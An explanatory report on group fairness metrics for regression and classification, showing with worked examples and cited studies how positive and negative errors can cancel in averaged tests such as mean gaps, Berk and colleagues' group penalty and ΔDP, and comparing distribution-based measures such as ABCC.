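# How averaging errors across groups can make an unfair model pass a group fairness test

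## What group fairness tests measure and how errors cancel

Group fairness is the branch of algorithmic fairness research that compares how a predictive model treats different groups of people, usually defined by a protected attribute such as race, sex or age. A predictive model uses information about a person, such as a credit history or a medical record, to estimate something not yet known, such as whether a borrower will repay or how much care a patient will need. A group fairness test compares the model's predictions across the groups and summarizes the comparison as a number, often a difference, with zero as the ideal.

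Many group fairness metrics are differences between averages, and two groups can have equal averages while their members fare very differently. Suppose a model overrates the low scorers in one group and underrates its high scorers, and does the reverse in the other group. If the errors within each group sum to zero, a test of average error shows no difference between the groups. Cancellation occurs when positive and negative errors, or gaps, sum to about zero although each is large.

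### Demographic parity and equalized odds

The standard definitions use only three quantities per person: the person's group A, the true outcome Y and the model's prediction Ŷ. In classification, the outcome is a category, most often yes or no. In regression, it is a number on a continuous scale, such as an income or a crime rate.

Demographic parity is the requirement that predictions be statistically independent of group membership, in symbols Ŷ ⊥ A. For yes/no predictions this means that the model selects the same share of every group. For numerical predictions Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, write the condition as

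P(Ŷ ≥ z | A = a) = P(Ŷ ≥ z) for every group a and every threshold z.

Anyone who later turns the score into a decision will select the same share of each group, whatever cut-off they choose.

Demographic parity does not take the true outcome into account. A model that predicts every outcome correctly therefore fails the test whenever the groups' outcome rates differ. A company passes if it hires from two groups at the same rate, even if it chooses carefully from one and carelessly from the other. *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to the widely used open-source fairness toolkit Fairlearn, takes the hiring example from a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan.

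Equalized odds requires predictions to be independent of group among people with the same true outcome, in symbols Ŷ ⊥ A | Y. For yes/no predictions, this means the groups must have the same true positive rate (the share of real positives that the model marks positive) and the same false positive rate (the share of real negatives that it wrongly marks positive). A perfect predictor always passes. Equalized odds is also called separation. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) treats the two terms as synonyms, while Xi and Yu (2025), in *FairReweighing*, use "separation" for the general condition and "equalized odds" for its yes/no form.

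### Why continuous outcomes push testers towards averages

With yes/no outcomes and two groups, a tester sorts people into four categories: group A positives, group A negatives, group B positives and group B negatives. Each category usually contains many people. As long as the tester keeps the categories separate, averaging the yes/no predictions within each one loses no information about how they are distributed. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, an average of 0.3 means that 30 per cent of the predictions are yes and 70 per cent are no.

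Regression has neither of these conveniences. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* that equalized odds makes sense for continuous outcomes but is very hard to check from data, "as each true label may be seen only once". If exactly one person in the data set earns 41,370 a year, there is nobody in the other group to compare them with. One of the paper's test cases is predicting the rate of violent crime in 1,994 American communities, 227 of which are in the minority group. To check equalized odds directly, a tester would need enough communities from both groups at every crime rate to compare the predictions, and 227 communities are too few to cover the whole range.

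There are ways around this. Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020), in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, explain that in regression the counts used in the yes/no case become continuous density functions, which a tester must either estimate numerically or assume have a convenient shape. Either method can go wrong, and a theorem limits what any test of conditional independence can achieve on continuous data. Xi and Yu wrote in 2025 that there was still no consensus on fairness metrics for regression.

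A simpler approach is to compute one average per group instead of checking the condition at every outcome. In *Controlling Attribute Effect in Linear Regression* (2013), Calders and colleagues fitted linear models under constraints on the mean outcome or on the residuals. In this report, a residual is the prediction minus the true outcome, so it is positive when the model predicts too high. Averages are still used this way. *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes a fair model as one for which certain statistics are similar across groups, and its example for regression is the mean prediction.

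In *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective*, Sheng, Zhang and Diao (2025) use the name "equalized odds" for a measure based on averages. Their definition for regression takes one performance figure per group, such as the mean squared error, and reports the largest difference between groups. They say they know of no earlier regression criterion of this kind, although Steinberg and colleagues had published approximations to the full condition five years earlier. The new definition measures whether the model is about equally accurate for each group overall, which is useful to know but a much weaker property than equalized odds in the usual sense.

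### A worked example

In this example, two groups of four people each have true outcomes of 20, 40, 60 and 80. The model's predictions are too close to the middle for group A and too extreme for group B.

| True outcome | Prediction, group A | Prediction, group B | Error, A | Error, B | Conditional gap (A minus B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 30 | 10 | +10 | −10 | +20 |
| 40 | 50 | 30 | +10 | −10 | +20 |
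| 60 | 50 | 70 | −10 | +10 | −20 |
| 80 | 70 | 90 | −10 | +10 | −20 |
| **Mean, signs kept** | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Mean, signs dropped** | | | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The conditional gap is the difference between the groups' average predictions among people with the same true outcome. Here it is 20 points on a scale of 0 to 100 in every row, so the model treats the groups differently at every outcome. Yet both groups have the same mean prediction (50), mean residual (0), mean absolute error (10) and mean squared error (100). Because the mean squared errors are equal, the model scores 0 under Sheng and colleagues' definition, which means perfect equalized odds.

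Suppose the outcome is a patient's need for care, and a hospital offers extra help to anyone with a predicted need of 60 or more. Two patients in each group have a true need that high. Both in group B get help, but in group A only the patient with a need of 80 does, because the model predicts 50 for the patient whose true need is 60. If the hospital lowers the cut-off to 25, group A has the advantage instead, because all four of its members qualify and the group B patient with the lowest need does not.

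The arithmetic behind the zeros is short. When both groups have the same mix of true outcomes, the mean gap, which is the difference between the groups' average predictions, is a weighted average of the conditional gaps:

mean gap = Σ P(Y = y) × [conditional gap at y], summed over all outcomes y.

Each outcome in the table has weight one quarter, so the mean gap is (20 + 20 − 20 − 20) / 4 = 0. The difference in mean residuals is also zero, since the true outcomes average 50 in both groups. If the two groups had different mixes of outcomes, the mean gap would include that difference, and even a perfect model would have a gap. Testers look at residuals partly because subtracting the true outcome removes this difference, but positive and negative residuals can still cancel when averaged.

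Dropping the signs of the errors stops them from cancelling within a group, but the table shows that it matters when the signs are dropped. The mean absolute error drops them before averaging within each group, so it correctly puts the typical error at 10 points. But it treats an error of 10 upwards the same as an error of 10 downwards, and the groups differed only in the direction of their errors. The measure in the bottom right cell detects this difference because it subtracts one group's error from the other's at each outcome before dropping the signs.

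Sheng and colleagues measure demographic parity in regression as the largest difference between the groups' shares of predictions at or below any threshold. For the eight people, this difference is 0.25, which suggests that something is wrong with the equalized odds score of 0. The two groups have identical true outcomes, so a model that satisfied equalized odds would also satisfy demographic parity, because its predictions would depend only on the outcome. A true 0 on equalized odds is therefore impossible here when demographic parity is 0.25. The two scores can occur together only because the equalized odds measure averages over everyone in a group.

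Errors can cancel in a similar way in real yes/no predictions. Xi and Yu recount an analysis of COMPAS, software that American courts have used to predict whether a defendant will re-offend. Its accuracy was similar for black and white defendants. But its false positive rate was about 20 per cent higher for black defendants and its false negative rate about 20 per cent lower, so it wrongly marked black defendants as dangerous more often and wrongly cleared white defendants more often. Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, so the extra false positives for black defendants were offset by their fewer false negatives. Equalized odds compares the two rates separately, so it detects the difference.

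### Samples, averages and means

A tester who computes a mean gap from a data set uses a sample in place of the population, one average in place of a condition at every outcome, and a mean in place of a whole distribution. These three substitutions are easy to confuse because a phrase like "empirical average" seems to cover them all, but they fail in different ways and have different remedies.

A fairness gap measured on a sample differs by chance from the gap in the whole population. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) prove a central limit theorem for the yes/no version of the demographic parity gap. For large samples, the error in the measured gap follows a bell curve whose width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so quadrupling the data halves the width. They object to the common practice of comparing one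 fairness number with a fixed threshold because it treats a subgroup of 10 people like one of 10,000. In their calculations, if a model rejects 90 per cent of the population, a subgroup whose members are all rejected must have at least 35 members for a test at the usual 5 per cent level to classify it as disadvantaged.

Sampling noise tends to make models look less fair than they are. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time for each of two groups, and each group has 100 people, the measured accuracies will differ by about 3.4 percentage points on average, purely by chance. With 10,000 people per group, the average difference falls to about a third of a point. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that several standard summaries of disparity across groups have this upward bias. They derive that the expected measured variance of performance across groups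 equals the true variance plus the average sampling variance of the groups' figures. On the Adult income data, a common benchmark in which some combinations of race and gender have fewer than 50 members, the usual summaries indicated statistically significant disparities that were no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the bias. In a particular small sample, chance can also hide a disparity. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) finds that metrics such as accuracy and recall move in jumps as the sample size changes, which can exaggerate or hide a disparity between groups.

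Errors can cancel because the test replaces a condition that must hold at every outcome with a single average. More data doesn't fix this. If each of the eight people in the table were copied a million times, sampling error would be negligible, but the mean gap and mean residuals would still be 0 and the conditional gaps would still be 20 points. If anything, the extra data would make the problem worse, because the confidence interval around the mean gap would be very narrow and centred on zero, and a tester would report with great confidence that there was no gap.

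Using sample data does not by itself cause cancellation. In the mean gap and the mean residual, positive and negative gaps go into the same sum, so they cancel just as completely in the exact population averages. Steinberg and colleagues noticed during an experiment that one of their measures, when they approximated it by "an empirical expectation", could give a good score to models that were "clearly unfair, but in equal amounts, to both groups". That wording could suggest that sampling is the cause. Gaps can also cancel when the sum is part of a model's training objective, as in the group fairness penalty of Berk and colleagues, which they say permits compensation between errors.

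Comparing group means is a weaker test than comparing whole distributions, because a mean shows where predictions are centred but not their spread or shape. In the table, group A's predictions run from 30 to 70 and group B's from 10 to 90, with standard deviations of about 14 and 32. The hospital's cut-off revealed that difference, but the mean of 50 did not. Fairlearn's guide defines demographic parity for regression as a condition at every threshold, as Agarwal and colleagues do, but within a few lines it offers comparing average predictions as "another way to think of" demographic parity. Agarwal and colleagues describe several earlier methods for fair regression as seeking "a more limited form of independence", expressed through a few summary statistics such as a correlation of zero.

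Predictions can be more spread out in one group than in another even when the tester compares only people with the same true outcome. Suppose that among people with a true outcome of 50, the model predicts 50 for everyone in group A, but in group B it predicts 30 for half and 70 for the other half. Both groups average 50, so the conditional gap is zero, and if the pattern repeats at other outcomes it is zero everywhere. But group B gets far less reliable predictions, and equalized odds fails because it requires the full distribution of predictions at each outcome to match across groups. Steinberg and colleagues make this objection to replacing conditional probabilities with conditional expectations (population averages among people who share a stated characteristic). They point out that groups can have different score variances and that the difference can do harm.

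The reverse case shows that errors can still cancel when a test compares full distributions. Suppose the true outcomes in both groups are 20, 40, 60 and 80. The model predicts all four correctly for group A, but predicts 80, 60, 40 and 20 for group B. The two distributions of predictions are identical, so demographic parity holds at every threshold, and the mean residual is zero in both groups. Yet between people with the same true outcome, the gaps in predictions are −60, −20, +20 and +60. A tester needs the whole distribution to detect differences in spread, but must also separate people by true outcome to detect opposite gaps like these.

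### Estimation error that helps one group and hurts the other

Sampling error has one effect that looks a good deal like cancellation. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study a planner who must use a single linear model for two groups, red and blue, each with its own relationship between personal characteristics and outcomes. The planner chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1 and wants the model that minimises

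λ × (red group's error) + (1 − λ) × (blue group's error),

where error means expected squared error. With unlimited data the planner would find the best model for that weight. With limited data the fitted model's coefficients are slightly off, and the question is who pays for it.

The best model minimizes the planner's weighted total of the two groups' errors. At that minimum, a small change in the coefficients that lowers one group's error must raise the other's, and the two effects cancel to first order once the planner weights them. A small mistake in the coefficients therefore raises the total only in proportion to the square of the mistake, while each group's own error changes in proportion to the mistake itself. If the coefficients are off by around 0.01, in suitable units, one group's error may rise by around 0.01 and the other's fall by around 0.01, while the total rises by only around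 0.0001. For a simple version of the problem, in which the planner already knows how characteristics vary within each group, Fallah and colleagues prove that with large samples each group has a chance of close to one half of ending up better off than under the ideal model. Both groups cannot gain at once, because the total is already at its minimum under the ideal model. Someone who monitors only the total could miss a substantial transfer of errors from one group to the other.

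These effects differ from those in the table of eight people in two ways. First, they offset each other across groups, so checking each group's error separately is enough to find them. In the table, the groups have the same average error, and the problem is within the groups. Second, the effects fade as the samples grow, because the gap between the errors under the fitted model and under the ideal one shrinks with the inverse square root of the groups' sample sizes, whatever weight the planner picks.

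Equal sample sizes do not ensure that estimation raises both groups' errors equally. In one simulation, Fallah and colleagues gave both groups 30 observations but made the blue group's characteristics more widely spread. Estimation raised the blue group's error more than the red group's on average, because the same mistake in a coefficient adds more error when it multiplies larger values. When they gave the groups 50 and 30 observations and the same spread, the increases were roughly equal.

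## A regression penalty that lets errors offset one another

In 2017 Berk and colleagues built cancellation into a training method on purpose and said plainly what it does. They proposed three fairness penalties for linear and logistic regression, two of which let a model make up for one error with another. A fairness penalty is an extra term in the quantity that a training algorithm minimizes, and it grows as a measure of unfairness grows. Here the algorithm looks for the coefficients that minimize

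prediction error + λ × fairness penalty + γ × size of the coefficients.

The number λ sets how much accuracy to give up for fairness. The last term helps prevent overfitting, which means fitting patterns in the training data that do not recur in new data.

### Squaring before averaging, or after

All three penalties start from cross pairs. A cross pair is two people, one from each group. The model's predictions for them differ by some amount Δ, always subtracted in the same order, and the pair gets a weight d(y, y′) that is larger the closer their true outcomes y and y′ are. For numerical outcomes Berk and colleagues chose

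d(y, y′) = e^(−(y − y′)²),

with outcomes measured in standard deviations. Two people with the same outcome get a weight of 1, two people half a standard deviation apart get 0.78, and two people two standard deviations apart get about 0.02. For yes/no outcomes the weight is 1 if the outcomes match and 0 if they don't.

If the groups have n₁ and n₂ members, there are n₁n₂ cross pairs, and the first two penalties are

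individual penalty = (1 / n₁n₂) × Σ d(y, y′) × Δ²

group penalty = [ (1 / n₁n₂) × Σ d(y, y′) × Δ ]².

The individual and group penalties differ only in whether they square before or after averaging. The individual penalty squares each difference and then averages, so every difference adds to it. The group penalty averages the signed differences and then squares the result.

In the earlier table of two groups of four, four cross pairs have equal outcomes, and their differences are +20, +20, −20 and −20. Averaged over those pairs, the individual penalty is 400 and the group penalty is 0. The group penalty is still 0 with the other twelve pairs included, for any weight that depends only on the distance between outcomes. This is because the example is symmetric, so every pair in which group A's member scores 40 higher has a mirror image in which group A's member scores 40 lower.

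Berk and colleagues define the penalties on samples for simplicity and note that the population versions follow from "replacing sums with expectations", so the offset is part of the definition.

The group penalty is usually the smaller of the two. By Jensen's inequality, the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. With weights, this becomes

group penalty ≤ (average weight) × (individual penalty),

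so the group penalty cannot exceed the individual one when the weights average to at most one, as they do under both of Berk and colleagues' choices. Larger weights can reverse the order. If every weight were 2 and every difference were 1, the individual penalty would be 2 and the group penalty 4.

Do, Putzel and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Generalized Linear Models with a Convex Penalty*, use an identity that shows what the group penalty leaves out:

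average of Δ² = (average of Δ)² + variance of Δ.

In the example, this becomes 400 = 0 + 400. All of the unfairness is in the variance, so the group penalty, which contains only the squared average, is zero. Do and colleagues say that Berk and colleagues penalized only the squared average, which is true of the group penalty but not of the individual one.

The third penalty, which Berk and colleagues call hybrid, is for yes/no outcomes. It averages the differences separately for pairs with "yes" outcomes and pairs with "no" outcomes, squares each average and adds the squares. Suppose the outcomes 20 and 40 in the example count as "no" and 60 and 80 as "yes". Group A's average prediction is then 20 points higher among the noes and 20 points lower among the yeses, so the hybrid penalty is 400 + 400 = 800, while the group penalty is still 0. Differences can still offset one another within the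 noes or within the yeses. If the four differences had been +20, −20, +20 and −20, the hybrid penalty would also have been 0.

### Equal means and balanced residuals

Two older criteria also rest on signed averages. Berk and colleagues call them equal means and balanced residuals, and credit them to the 2013 work of Calders and colleagues. Equal means requires the groups to have the same average prediction. Balanced residuals requires them to have the same mean residual, which Zink and Rose (2019), in *Fair Regression for Health Care Spending*, write as

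mean of (Ŷ − Y) in one group − mean of (Ŷ − Y) in the other group = 0.

If every pair of people from different groups gets the same weight, Berk and colleagues' group penalty is the squared gap between the group means, up to a constant. They added a similarity weight so that the penalty compares like with like. But all the comparisons still go into one sum, so a gap among people with high outcomes can cancel an opposite gap among people with low outcomes.

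Calders and colleagues also had a version that sorts people into strata and compares means within each stratum, to leave alone the differences that legitimate factors explain. *Convex Fairness Constrained Model* (2020) points out that this fails if the number of strata is wrong, because a stratum can then still contain differences with a legitimate explanation. Anyone who sorts cross pairs into buckets by outcome faces a similar choice, because errors can offset one another inside wide buckets, while narrow ones may hold too few people from one of the groups.

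### What the penalties cost in accuracy

Berk and colleagues trained models with their penalties on six data sets.

| Data set | What the model predicts | Size | Smaller group | Groups by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 32,561 | 10,771 | Gender |
| Communities and Crime | Violent crime rate | 1,994 | 227 | Race |
| COMPAS | Violent re-offending within two years | 3,373 | 1,455 | Race |
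| Default | Default on credit card payments | 30,000 | 11,888 | Gender |
| Law School | Passing the bar exam | 27,478 | 12,079 | Gender |
| Sentencing | Length of prison sentence | 5,969 | 385 | Gender |

They used 10-fold cross-validation, training on nine tenths of the data and testing on the remaining tenth, in rotation. For the three largest data sets, they did this three times, on random samples of 30 to 50 per cent of the data. They also sampled the cross pairs, taking twice as many as there were people in the smaller group. For Communities and Crime, that meant 454 of about 400,000 possible pairs. They report that using more pairs made little difference to the results and could make the optimization software unstable.

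They defined a "price of fairness" to compare how much the penalties increase prediction error. They required the penalty to fall to a given fraction of its value under the unpenalized model, then divided the resulting prediction error by the unpenalized model's error. A price of 1 means that prediction error did not increase. Each penalty is measured relative to its own starting value, so halving the group penalty and halving the individual penalty are not equally large improvements for the people concerned.

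The loss of accuracy from requiring fairness varied a great deal between data sets. It stayed low for COMPAS and Sentencing, and rose steadily for Communities and Crime and for Law School as the requirement tightened. With the unscaled penalties, individual fairness reduced accuracy more than group fairness did on most data sets, as Jensen's inequality would suggest. The exceptions were COMPAS and Default, where the group penalty could reduce accuracy more when Berk and colleagues required low levels of unfairness.

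That is surprising, because the group penalty is the smaller one for any given model. Berk and colleagues attribute it to overfitting. Models trained with the group penalty overfitted more, so cross-validation tended to select a larger γ for them, which keeps the coefficients smaller and can reduce accuracy on new data.

They don't derive the tendency to overfit, but the algebra of a linear model offers a plausible reason. The difference in predictions for a pair is the coefficient vector w multiplied by the difference in the pair's features. Summing over pairs before squaring therefore gives

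group penalty = (w · v)²,

where v is a single vector, the weighted average difference in features between the groups. Communities and Crime has 128 features, so the group penalty restrains the coefficients in one direction and leaves 127 free. The individual penalty adds up squares over many directions, and so restrains the coefficients in much the same way as the γ term does.

The same algebra suggests that cancellation in a model trained this way is not just a coincidence. A constant prediction would bring the group penalty to zero, but so would any coefficients at right angles to v, and the algorithm selects whichever of these reduces accuracy least. The objective does not reward treating people with the same outcome alike.

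### Should one error make up for another?

Letting errors offset one another is easiest to justify when the harm depends on a group's average error. In several American health insurance markets, a formula predicts each enrollee's spending, and regulators adjust insurers' payments to match. An insurer can use an overpayment for one enrollee to cover an underpayment for another. But if the formula underpays for a group on average, insurers lose money on that group and have a reason to design plans that its members will avoid.

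Zink and Rose studied this with a sample of 100,000 enrollees, 13.8 per cent of whom had a diagnosed mental health or substance use disorder. Ordinary regression underpredicted that group's spending by an average of $1,872 a person and overpredicted everyone else's by $293. When they constrained the regression to match the group's average spending, the shortfall fell to $46, while the share of variation in spending that the model explained fell only from 12.9 to 12.4 per cent. A penalty on the squared difference in mean residuals left a shortfall of $1,208 at its best setting.

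An individual penalty would suit this problem badly because it measures imprecision along with unequal treatment. Nearly 88 per cent of the variation in spending is unexplained, so differences between paired enrollees would mostly reflect how unpredictable medical bills are. This problem is general. Suppose that among people with a true outcome of 50, a model predicts 30 for half of each group and 70 for the other half. The groups get identical treatment at that outcome, and equalized odds holds. But the predictions differ by 40 points in half of the cross pairs, so the average squared difference is 800.

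Averages are also easier to explain, which is why Li, Park and Dao Duc (2025) base a statistical test on them in *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models*. They acknowledge that criteria based on averages may not capture every disparity between distributions.

The objection to letting errors offset one another is that a patient whose need the model underrates gains nothing when it overrates somebody else's. Berk and colleagues themselves give a harsher example, in which group fairness lets wrongful arrests of people of one race make up for wrongful arrests of people of another. A police force could then improve its fairness score by arresting more innocent people. Under individual fairness, they write, "every injustice is charged to the model".

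In the insurance example, offsets are harmless only as long as insurers cannot separate the overpaid enrollees from the underpaid ones. Zink and Rose cite evidence that insurers can identify underpaid groups, and they warn that underpayment could go undetected in many lesser-known groups. Suppose a formula overpays for depression and underpays for schizophrenia by the same total. The average error for mental health is then zero, but an insurer that can tell the two conditions apart still has a reason to deter patients with schizophrenia from enrolling.

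Averaging only among people with the same outcome resolves most of the dispute. Do and colleagues define a measure that sorts numerical outcomes into a limited number of ranges, squares the gap between the groups' average predictions at each outcome, and adds up the squares. In the four-person example, the squared gap is 400 at every outcome. In the case of the 30s and 70s, the measure is correctly zero. They concede that it is weaker than full independence, since it compares only means. It is also hard to minimize because in general it is not convex, so an algorithm can get stuck at a solution that is not the best one. In practice, they minimize a convex upper bound based on squared differences between pairs, which again penalizes imprecision.

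### Penalties since 2017

Zink and Rose propose an extension of Berk and colleagues' idea that they present as comparing individual residuals instead of mean residuals. But its formula averages the signed differences over all cross pairs before squaring, so it is zero for the four-person example. They left it out of their experiments because it would have needed about 1.2 billion comparisons for their sample.

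*Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty* (Scutari, Panero and Proissl, 2021) does square the differences before summing them in its version of the individual penalty, but it applies the penalty only to the part of the prediction that comes directly from the protected attribute. With one yes/no attribute, that part differs by the same amount in every cross pair, so there are no opposite signs to cancel. The penalty also doesn't measure gaps that arise through other features. Both papers suggest the distance |y − y′| as an example of the weight d, which reverses Berk and colleagues' scheme because pairs with equal outcomes get a weight of zero.

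One of the comparison methods in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) still averages first. It averages the raw scores within each demographic group in a batch of training data, then penalizes the squared differences between those averages.

Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, penalize each group by the reference group's true positive rate minus its own, without squaring the difference. They calculate both rates from predicted probabilities. If a group has a higher rate than the reference group, its penalty is negative and can offset another group's positive penalty in the total. When they later choose how heavily to weight each group, they prevent this by counting negative gaps as zero. For numerical outcomes, they propose the signed difference in mean residuals,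 which is zero in the four-person example.

They tested the yes/no version on 67,901 kidney patients, 2,817 of whom developed end-stage disease in the year the model was predicting. Without a penalty, the true positive rate was 6 percentage points lower for Black patients than for white patients, 8 points lower for Hispanic non-white patients and 15 points lower for Asian patients. One set of penalty weights removed the first two gaps and reduced the average gap to about 1 point, with almost no loss of accuracy, but the gap for Asian patients was still 10 points. That gap barely affected the average because Asian patients made up only 2 per cent of the sample, not because other gaps cancelled it out.

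Another response is to penalize group and individual unfairness separately. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, review methods that pursue both kinds of fairness and find that the most common approach is to add penalty terms to the training objective. They argue that neither kind is enough alone, because equal group averages do not guarantee fair treatment of individuals, and treating similar individuals consistently can carry old inequalities forward if the features reflect them.

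Benítez-Peña and colleagues treat individuals as similar if they have similar features, whereas Berk and colleagues treat them as similar if they have similar outcomes. In Berk and colleagues' family of penalties, an individual penalty of zero makes the group penalty zero too. When similarity is based on features, individual and group fairness can conflict. If a model's predictions differ between groups, adjusting them afterwards to satisfy demographic parity means giving different predictions to people who differ only in group. Adding a separate individual term also doesn't stop errors from offsetting one another in the group term. The group terms that Benítez-Peña and colleagues list include covariance constraints, which allow offsets, and their own formula for equalized odds adds the signed gaps in true and false positive rates, so opposite gaps can cancel.

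*Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) fixes the share of each group's predictions that may fall at or below each of several cut-offs, instead of using means. In the four-person example, the hospital's cut-off of 60 would be enough to show the difference.

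## Equal average predictions with unequal distributions

Cut-offs matter in classification too, because most classifiers estimate a probability before making a decision. A lender's model might estimate that an applicant has a 0.7 chance of repaying, and the lender approves everyone at or above some threshold. Testers usually check for demographic parity by comparing either the groups' average probabilities or the share of each group that passes the threshold. Researchers call both gaps ΔDP. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Retiring ΔDP* that a model can score zero on either one while clearly violating demographic parity, and they propose two measures that compare the groups' whole distributions of probabilities.

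### Averaging the acceptance gap over thresholds

In what follows, a score is a predicted probability between 0 and 1.

| Measure | What it compares between the groups | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean gap | Average scores | 0 to 1 |
| Acceptance gap at threshold t | Shares with a score of at least t | 0 to 1 |
| ABPC (area between probability density curves) | Height of the density curves at every score | 0 to 2 |
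| ABCC (area between cumulative curves) | Shares with a score of at most x, for every x | 0 to 1 |

A density curve f is a smoothed histogram of a group's scores, and a cumulative curve F gives the share of the group at or below each score. With both integrals running from 0 to 1, the two new measures are

ABPC = ∫ |f₀(x) − f₁(x)| dx

ABCC = ∫ |F₀(x) − F₁(x)| dx.

Each is zero only if the groups' scores have the same distribution, which is what demographic parity requires.

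ABCC is the acceptance gap averaged over all thresholds. The share of a group that passes threshold t is one minus the share below it, so the gap at t is |F₀(t) − F₁(t)|, and summing this over all t gives ABCC.

The mean gap turns out to be an average over thresholds as well. Someone with a score of 0.7 passes every threshold from 0 to 0.7, which is seven tenths of them. A group's average score is therefore its acceptance rate averaged over all thresholds, and

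mean gap = |∫ (group 0's acceptance rate at t − group 1's acceptance rate at t) dt|.

The mean gap adds up the signed differences in acceptance rate across thresholds and then takes the absolute value, while ABCC takes the absolute value at each threshold before adding. If one group has the higher acceptance rate at some thresholds and the other group at the rest, the differences cancel in the mean gap but not in ABCC. The mean gap can never exceed ABCC, and the two are equal when the same group's acceptance rate is at least as high as the other's at every threshold. Otherwise, ABCC is larger by twice the amount that cancels, so subtracting the mean gap from ABCC measures the cancellation.

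In an example from Han and colleagues, Group A has five people, four with a score of 0.4 and one with 0.9. Group B has six people, all with a score of 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, so the gap between their means is zero.

| Threshold | Group A accepted | Group B accepted | Difference (A minus B) | Difference × width of range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.4, up to 0.5 | 20% | 100% | −80 points | −0.08 |
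| Above 0.5, up to 0.9 | 20% | 0% | +20 points | +0.08 |
| Above 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The values in the last column add up to 0, and their absolute values add up to 0.16, which is the ABCC. A lender with a threshold of 0.5 would approve everyone in group B and one person in five in group A.

In that example, the acceptance gap at 0.5 shows a difference that the mean gap misses, but the reverse can also happen. Suppose one group has scores of 0.35 and 0.55 and the other has 0.45 and 0.65. At a threshold of 0.5, one person in each group passes, so the acceptance gap is zero. At 0.6, nobody in the first group passes and half of the second group does, so the gap is 0.5 by the definition, although Han and colleagues print 0.67. The mean gap and ABCC are both 0.1, because the second group's acceptance rate is at least as high as the first's at every threshold. Thresholds do change in practice.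 Han and colleagues mention colleges, where the numbers of places and applicants change from year to year, and doctors who adjust a diagnostic threshold to a patient's family history.

### What the two areas leave out

ABCC is also a Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance one group's scores must move to match the other's. In the lending example, four fifths of group A's scores move up by 0.1 and one fifth move down by 0.4, which again gives 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16. ABPC weights every move equally, however short. If everyone in one group scored 0.500 and everyone in the other 0.501, ABPC would be at its maximum of 2 with fine enough smoothing, while ABCC would be 0.001. However, any one-to-one rescaling of the scores leaves ABPC unchanged but can shrink ABCC.

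ABCC has the opposite weakness because it gives every threshold the same weight, including many that nobody would use. The lender's 80-point gap adds only 0.08 to ABCC because it covers a tenth of the threshold range. Anyone who knows which threshold a model will use should also check the acceptance gap there.

ABCC is easier to estimate than ABPC. A tester can calculate it directly from the sorted scores, and the mean squared error of the estimate falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the sample size. ABPC requires a smoothed curve for each group, and its error falls more slowly, in proportion to N^(−4/5). As with other measures of disparity, estimates of both tend to be too high in small samples.

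### Training a model to close the mean gap

Han and colleagues trained neural networks with and without a fairness penalty on the mean gap, ten times each. On the Adult income data, they obtained these results with gender as the group, in percentage points:

| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean gap | 25.93 | 1.30 | 95% |
| Acceptance gap | 21.84 | 15.58 | 29% |
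| ABPC (maximum 200) | 98.62 | 80.62 | 18% |

The penalty removed nearly all of the mean gap, and accuracy fell only from 85.5 to 85.0 per cent. But most of the difference in acceptance rates remained, and the two density curves were nearly as far apart as before. With race as the group, ABPC fell by 4 per cent and ABCC by 46 per cent, from 20.03 to 10.79.

Comparing the mean gap with ABCC shows where the cancellation came from. Here are five more comparisons from the same experiments, all on American census data:

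| Data set | Groups by | Mean gap, no penalty | ABCC, no penalty | Mean gap, penalty | ABCC, penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KDD Census | Race | 3.73 | 3.73 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| KDD Census | Gender | 5.99 | 5.99 | 0.86 | 1.04 |
| ACS-Income | Race | 7.47 | 7.47 | 1.66 | 2.48 |
| ACS-Income | Gender | 7.97 | 7.97 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| ACS-Employment | Gender | 6.73 | 7.12 | 0.39 | 3.30 |

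Without the penalty, ABCC and the mean gap agree in four of the five rows. In those four, one group had a larger share of its predictions above practically every threshold, so no differences cancelled out and the mean gap was a good measure. With the penalty, ABCC is larger than the mean gap in four rows, and more than eight times as large in the ACS-Employment row. Training to reduce the mean gap seems to have caused most of the cancellation that made it misleading.

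The penalty is still useful. For income and gender in the ACS data, the mean gap and ABCC both fell by 80 per cent. For employment, ABCC fell by 54 per cent, much less than the 94 per cent fall in the mean gap.

The discrepancy was larger for images. Han and colleagues also trained models to predict whether human labellers had called a celebrity's face attractive. In one comparison, the penalty cut the mean gap from 41.87 to 2.00 points, but the acceptance gap was still 30 points and ABCC was 22.

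They conclude that earlier work underestimated the tension between fairness and accuracy, because the models that kept their accuracy had not become fair, and adversarially trained models that did better on the new measures usually lost more accuracy. The evidence for this is incomplete because they leave training a model to minimize ABPC or ABCC directly, which they say is possible, to future work. Their results therefore don't show how much accuracy a model has to give up to match whole distributions.

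### Two models with equal averages

In a simulation, Centorrino, Florens and Loubes (2022), in *Fairness constraint in Structural Econometrics and Application to fair estimation*, found that very different distributions can satisfy the same constraint on averages exactly. They use "statistical parity", which is usually another name for demographic parity, to mean only that the groups have equal average scores. They leave constraints on whole distributions to later work because these are nonlinear and harder to impose.

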